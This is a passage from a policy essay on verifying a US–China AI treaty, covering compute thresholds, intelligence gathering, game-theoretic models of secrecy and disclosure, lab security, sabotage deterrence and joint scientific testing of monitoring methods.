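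Another way to reduce intrusion would be to limit only superintelligence and leave ordinary commercial and military systems alone. Inspectors might then need to see only the largest clusters, and Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a dangerous new model than to check what existing models are doing. But such a ban could still require inspections of fairly ordinary data centres. Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would require, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. They therefore set their limit at 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of what Moonshot is thought to have used for Kimi K2.5. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

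### What the draft treaty leaves to national intelligence

Even with these inspections, the draft treaty depends heavily on spying. It describes the parties' own information gathering as a key source of evidence, and directs the United States and China each to run a separate verification effort based on its existing intelligence services. Like the 1972 missile agreements, it forbids interference with national technical means, but its definition of these includes cyber and signals collection as well as satellites. Agencies that a government built up before the talks would therefore still be useful afterward.

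National intelligence would matter most where inspections were unavailable. A challenge inspection needs the approval of the whole executive council, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. If both agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and proposes interviews with AI researchers, because satellites cannot detect forbidden research.

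The parties would have 120 days to register their chips and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where most large data centres are, and think the agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, they rely on domestic authorities, who answer to the government that might be cheating.

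By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days if it worked just as efficiently, so a hidden site of that size could finish an illegal run before anyone requested an inspection. A government might need a source inside the rival's programme to find the site in time, and it would probably have to recruit that source before the talks began.

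## How do secrecy and voluntary disclosure change the incentive?

The money and effort a government needs to gather intelligence depend partly on its rival. The rival can increase them by guarding its laboratories and hiding its computing clusters, or reduce them, sometimes to nothing, by publishing its results and inviting visitors.

### The price of a rival's intelligence

In case B, a proposer that could tell weak receivers from strong ones gained 0.08 at the receiver's expense. Suppose getting this intelligence costs 0.05, so the proposer spies. If the receiver spends 0.02 on security, which raises that cost to 0.1, the proposer stops spying and the receiver is 0.06 better off on average. The two states together also do better, because talks succeed either way and they spend 0.02 on security instead of 0.05 on spying.

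In case A, the same intelligence prevents failed talks, and the two states together gain 0.05 from it after paying for it. Security that raised the cost of gathering it to 0.12 would make talks fail again, but the receiver expects 0.4 either way. If it wants tight security for another reason, such as stopping thieves, the lost deals will not deter it. A strong receiver that could bargain for part of the gain would take the lost deals into account, and might want its rival to know how strong it is.

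Secrecy also works only if states practice it whether they are weak or strong. In case B, only a weak receiver benefits from hiding its strength, because a strong one gets 0.6 either way. But if only weak receivers paid for security, the proposer could infer that any receiver with security was weak and offer it 0.2. Security that discourages only some spying may be worse than either no security or security that deters all spying, if moderate learning costs are dangerous when a state is learning a rival's strength, as they are when it is learning its own.

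### Keeping a rival guessing

So far, the receiver has started with a secret. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that two states with no secrets have reason to create some. Each keeps the other uncertain about how heavily it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war.

A small example adapted from Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Investing in Failure*, with invented figures, shows the mechanism. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each secretly decides whether to spend 0.15 on arms, and an outside body then proposes an equal split. If either refuses, they fight. An armed state gets 0.7 from fighting an unarmed one, which gets 0.1. Two armed states get 0.2 each, and two unarmed states get 0.4 each. Unarmed states accept the split. Armed states refuse it, because their answer matters only when the rival accepts, and only unarmed rivals accept, so refusing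 gets them 0.7 instead of 0.5.

A state therefore gains 0.2 by arming if its rival is unarmed and 0.1 if its rival is armed. It would arm if it were sure its rival was unarmed, but would not spend the money if it were sure its rival was armed. In the equilibrium where both states behave alike, each arms half the time. They fight three-quarters of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.3, compared with 0.5 if neither could arm.

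In these models, peace cannot be guaranteed when states arm in secret. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues explain in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019) that weapons a rival cannot see do not deter it. If both states knew there would be no war, each would secretly spend its weapons money on something else.

For AI, this suggests that the two governments are partly responsible for their ignorance about each other's computing capacity, because each invests where the other cannot see. Intelligence would then need constant renewal, and it is less clear that more of it would reduce secret investment. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether espionage or inspections would lead to more arming or less. In their model, direct peace talks make war less likely for any given level of arms. But this also makes arming less dangerous, so unless arming is very cheap or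 very expensive, states arm more and the overall risk of war rises.

### Feigning weakness

A strong state would normally want its rival to know its strength, so that it could demand better terms. In late 1950, China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking over North Korea, yet it hid the army that might have deterred them. Its troops marched through the mountains at night, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when aircraft appeared. American commanders thought they faced at most 70,000 Chinese soldiers. There were more than 300,000, and they defeated the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on 24 November.

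Slantchev (2009) argues in *Feigning Weakness* that a display of strength may win concessions, but if it fails, the rival goes to war better prepared. A strong state may therefore hide its strength by asking for no more than a weak one would.

Suppose a state makes a single demand for a share of a prize worth 1. The state is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only it knows which. If its rival refuses, they fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.02. The rival can first mobilise extra forces, which reduces its own payoff by 0.1. Mobilising cuts a strong state's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, but a weak state's only from 0.3 to 0.25, so it is worthwhile only against a strong state.

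In one equilibrium of Slantchev's model with these figures, a strong state reveals its strength by demanding 0.62. The rival refuses 91 per cent of the time and mobilises, which leaves the strong state with 0.48 from the war. A weak state demands 0.42, and the rival refuses only 20 per cent of the time and does not mobilise. A strong state that makes this smaller demand gets only 0.42 if the rival accepts, but 0.78 from a war against an unmobilised rival if the rival refuses. Both demands are worth about 0.49 on average to the strong state, and it makes the smaller one a quarter of the time.

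A larger advantage from surprise makes such feints rarer, because the rival has more to lose from being deceived and so mobilises on less suspicion. If a strong state would beat an unprepared rival with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, it feigns weakness only a sixth of the time.

Slantchev says the mechanism applies wherever making a threat might prompt a response that would make the threat less effective if carried out. AI talks could fit this description, though that is an inference. If Chinese companies had solved their chip shortage, Beijing could announce it and demand better terms, but Washington might respond by tightening controls on manufacturing tools, so Beijing might prefer to say nothing. A lack of visible progress would then be weak evidence of no progress, and Washington would have more reason to keep spying on a rival that looked weak. Slantchev also suggests that democracies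 may be at a disadvantage in a crisis, because open debate makes it hard for their leaders to hide their resolve.

### When using intelligence gives it away

A government may be unable to use the intelligence it gathers without revealing what it knows. The classic analysis of this problem comes from Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns, who worked under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1965 and 1968. They studied gradual disarmament, in which neither side knows what an agreement would be worth to it. Sorin recounts in *Reviews and Comments* that their reports circulated among a few specialists for almost 30 years before MIT Press published them in 1995.

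*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) includes one of their examples. A coin toss decides which of two games the players will play repeatedly. Only the first player learns the result. In every round, the first player chooses a row while the second chooses a column, and both then see the choices. The first player wins the amount shown, and the second loses it.

| First player's choice | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
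|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first player's obvious plan, choosing top in game 1 and bottom in game 2, reveals to the second player which game it is. The plan earns 1/2 on average in the first round, when the second player has to guess. After that it earns nothing, because the second player chooses right in game 1 and left in game 2. Over a long game, the average falls to 0.

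The first player does better by ignoring the information and choosing top or bottom at random each round. The second player then learns nothing, and the first player earns an average of 1/4 per round. A further calculation shows the value of waiting. The table gives the total that each plan guarantees.

| Rounds | Act on the information at once | Never act on it | Act on it only in the last round |
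|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

A player who did not know the result of the toss could also earn 1/4 a round by choosing at random. Waiting until the last round to use the information therefore adds only 0.25 to the total, however long the game lasts. In longer games the first player can do slightly better by revealing a little of the information earlier. Over four rounds, one such plan guarantees about 1.29 instead of 1.25. But the gain per round from having the information shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

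In other games, the first player does best by making partial use of its information. In another of Renault's examples, a player who either acts fully on the information or ignores it earns 0 in the long run. The best plan is to pick the row that fits the true game with probability 3/4 and the other row with probability 1/4, then repeat that choice in every round. This earns 1 a round, because the second player learns something but remains unsure. In some games, the first player can use everything it knows without putting itself at a disadvantage, so the dilemma depends on whether the other side can exploit what it learns.

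Although these games leave no room for a deal that benefits both players, they suggest that a government facing the same AI rival for years can seldom freely use what it knows about that rival. If Washington blocked a shipment of smuggled chips that only an informant could have known about, it would probably lose the informant.

### Evidence that governments keep to themselves

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) finds the same problem in nuclear politics. States often want to reveal intelligence that another country is breaking international rules, but hold back because doing so would expose their sources and methods.

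Sometimes the stakes are high enough to justify exposing intelligence sources and methods. During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy released U-2 spy plane photographs that proved Soviet missiles were in Cuba. Declassified memos show that this did considerable damage to American sources and methods, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*. Kennedy acted as if he were in the last round of the repeated game, putting the immediate benefit of disclosure ahead of future intelligence gathering.

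Keeping intelligence secret can also leave inspectors with little to find. In April 2007 the head of Israel's Mossad, Meir Dagan, told the American national security adviser about a secret reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, according to The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. Israel bombed it that September. American officials briefed the public in April 2008, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached the site that June. By then Syria had bulldozed earth over the remains and put up a new building. The silence was partly to protect sources, but Israel also wanted to avoid provoking Syria into retaliating.

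*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, another article by Carnegie and Carson, gives a second reason to keep quiet about violations. Publicising them shows other states how common cheating is and makes it look more threatening, which can weaken the rules the publicity was meant to defend.

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can receive secret evidence, analyse it and act on it without publishing it. Acton (2014) agrees in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence is critical to effective verification, though it creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors. An AI secretariat like the one Daley proposes would need to be able to handle secret evidence in this way. Otherwise, a government might detect an undeclared training run and say nothing. If governments expected such silence, they would have less reason to collect evidence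 of violations and less to fear from committing them.

### When silence is bad news

If a state can prove its strength, its rivals may take silence as a sign of weakness. Suppose a state's strength is equally likely to be worth 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 in negotiations, and it gets terms that match its rival's estimate. If states of all three strengths stayed silent, each would get the average, 0.4. The strongest would therefore prove its strength and get 0.6. The average for those still silent would then be 0.3, so the middle one would also prove its strength, leaving only the weakest silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument separately in 1981, mainly about sellers who know the quality of their goods. If it held for AI, governments would need few spies, because states would disclose all but the weakest programmes.

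The argument fails if proving strength also exposes something else of value. Suppose inspectors who confirmed a state's strength would also see secrets worth 0.35 to that state. The middle state would gain at most 0.2 by coming forward, so it would stay silent. The strongest could then gain no more than 0.3, so it would stay silent too. A rival could no longer infer anything about strength from silence, and would have to spy if it wanted to know.

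Voluntary disclosure can also fail because of how the two sides bargain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where a party gains nothing by proving its position, because the other side then offers only just enough to be accepted. In Case B, for example, a strong receiver gets 0.6 whether or not it proves its strength, so it may stay silent, and a weak receiver then gets 0.6 as well. But if the proposer expects strong receivers to come forward, it will offer a silent receiver 0.2. The weak receiver is then worse off than if nobody could prove anything, which is one of the possibilities the paper identifies.

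Even a truthful disclosure can mislead if a government chooses it for its effect. In a small game from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player picks the option with the better worst case. The other player truthfully reveals what it would do after one of the options, which makes that option look safer. The cautious player switches to it, and the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3. A government could select facts about its AI programme in the same way, so its rival would still want independent information.

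### Disclosure with conditions attached

A state might agree to reveal a secret if it could control how its rival used it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can each make a binding commitment to disclose private information only if the other has committed to an acceptable response. They prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments let the agents reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

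Suppose that in Case A a strong receiver could prove that its breakdown value is 0.6, but the proof would show the proposer how to sabotage the receiver's data centres and cut that value to 0.3. The receiver keeps quiet, the proposer offers 0.2, and talks fail. Now suppose the proposer can commit to offering 0.65 and leaving the data centres alone if it sees the proof. The receiver discloses and gets 0.65, and the proposer keeps 0.35 instead of its breakdown value of 0.2.

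DiGiovanni and Clifton consider computer programs that can read each other's code to check what the other will do. Governments cannot check each other's intentions this way, so a state that had learned where a rival's data centres were vulnerable could not prove that its armed forces would ignore the information.

A mediator offers a partial substitute. Meirowitz and colleagues describe one who hears each side in private and then proposes a settlement, without always revealing what the other side said. A strong state therefore sometimes doesn't learn that its opponent is weak, and accepts less than it would otherwise demand. This reduces the reward for secretly arming. In their model, such mediation lowers both arming and the risk of war, whereas direct talks raise both. By inference, a neutral body that received both countries' chip inventories might do more good by using them to judge a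 proposed threshold than by passing them on to the other side.

### Tighter security and more reporting

American AI companies have been making themselves harder to spy on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) noted that in September 2024 none of them met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its model weights, designed mainly to resist non-state attackers. That July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers and limited which employees could see new algorithms.

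These measures make theft harder, but they also make it harder to learn how good an unreleased model is, which a negotiator might want to know for harmless reasons. The companies have little reason to consider this second effect, like the receiver in case A that tightened its security against thieves. Protection against ordinary criminals probably would not stop a major intelligence agency, so for now it may do more to increase the effort Beijing spends than to limit what it learns.

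Reporting laws reduce secrecy. Belfield described an American executive order that required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, though they may redact trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

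Beijing can read whatever these laws make public without spying. The confidential reports help officials who know too little about their own companies' systems, but they also put valuable information in one more place that a spy could target. Washington learns little from either kind of report about Chinese developers that are not subject to these laws.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that independent evaluators be embedded inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators might shorten the disclosure lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but their effect on talks with China would depend on who received their findings and whether Chinese officials believed them. Those officials have little reason to trust evaluators that an American company has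 chosen and let in.

If several leading companies let evaluators in, a company that refused might start to look as if it had a dangerous model to hide. But a Chinese company could refuse because it feared that the evaluators would spy for Washington, just as a state may refuse treaty inspectors, so its refusal would not show that it was hiding one. Matching American and Chinese schemes, in which each country's evaluators reported an agreed set of results to a shared body, would be more informative than American companies acting alone.

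### Deterrence that needs a clear view

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may be able to restrain one another without a treaty. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. Neither side would make such a bid, because each would expect the other to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

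If a state could see its rival's progress clearly, it would have no need to attack on suspicion, and the rival could not hope to finish before anyone noticed. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a similar conclusion about military investment in general. If investments are perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters them and peace holds. If investments can escape detection, a state may try to complete one before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

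Poor visibility causes mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. The government would lose 0.5 from the breakthrough and 0.1 from sabotage that prevented it, so it attacks if the probability rises above 20 per cent. A warning from an intelligence source that is right 80 per cent of the time raises the probability to 31 per cent, and the government attacks. More than two-thirds of attacks prompted by such warnings would hit a rival that was not close to a breakthrough.

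The main criticism of relying on sabotage as a deterrent is that states may not be able to see enough of each other's AI projects, or may lose that ability. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that sabotage deters reliably only if states can see deep into each other's projects and disrupt them. They accept that both are probably possible while training needs many thousands of chips, but think this could change. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that spies inside a rival's leading project could learn much of what satellites miss.

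Security is the hardest part of deterrence by sabotage. According to Barnett and Scher, laboratories would need to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Companies that keep strengthening their defences could shut those governments out, ending deterrence without anyone having decided to. A state that feared sabotage would also have a strong reason to hide and disperse its computing clusters. Doing so would destroy the visibility that made the arrangement safe.

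Barnett and Scher favour a competing plan, an international halt to advanced AI development. Their objection holds even if readers reject that plan, because it rests on what spies and satellites can detect. Relying on sabotage also changes the purpose of intelligence, since a government must learn where to strike. Its rival cannot easily tell whether a spy is looking for reassurance or for targets.

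### Finding facts together

When two governments study the same question in secret, they duplicate the work, and neither can be sure what the other has concluded. The joint testing that Daley recommends would avoid both problems. Its best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, the international group that developed methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban.

An earlier attempt at such work went wrong. In the summer of 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land, with some ships and aircraft, could police a ban on nuclear tests. Within months, American scientists had new data from their own underground explosions, which suggested that small tests would be harder to identify than the experts had assumed. The Soviet Union objected to reopening a question it considered settled. Because only the Americans had produced the new data,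 the Soviets could treat them as a bargaining tactic.

In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members generated their data jointly. They designed a worldwide network for exchanging seismic measurements and ran three large trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The group's instructions were technical, so it left governments to decide the political question of how much doubt was acceptable in enforcing a treaty. This let the scientists keep working through years when no treaty was in sight. When negotiations on a complete test ban began in 1994, the diplomats had a tested design to start from.

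American and Chinese engineers could study similar questions about AI by building a test cluster in a third country and trying to conceal a training run from each other's monitors. They could measure how well power readings or network traffic distinguish training from ordinary use, and test whether slow cables between chips prevent large runs. Both governments need the answers to choose a threshold, and neither would have to open a working laboratory to the other to get them.

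Joint work would replace only some of the spying. The Group of Scientific Experts studied how to detect explosions, not how many warheads each side had or what terms it would accept. Similarly, a joint trial could show that monitors would detect 90 per cent of large training runs without revealing how many chips China owns. A government might also hold back its best detection methods, since showing them would teach its rival how to evade them. The seismologists had less of this problem because seismic waves reach everyone's instruments, whereas much of the evidence of a hidden training run would be available only to a state that had found a way to collect it.
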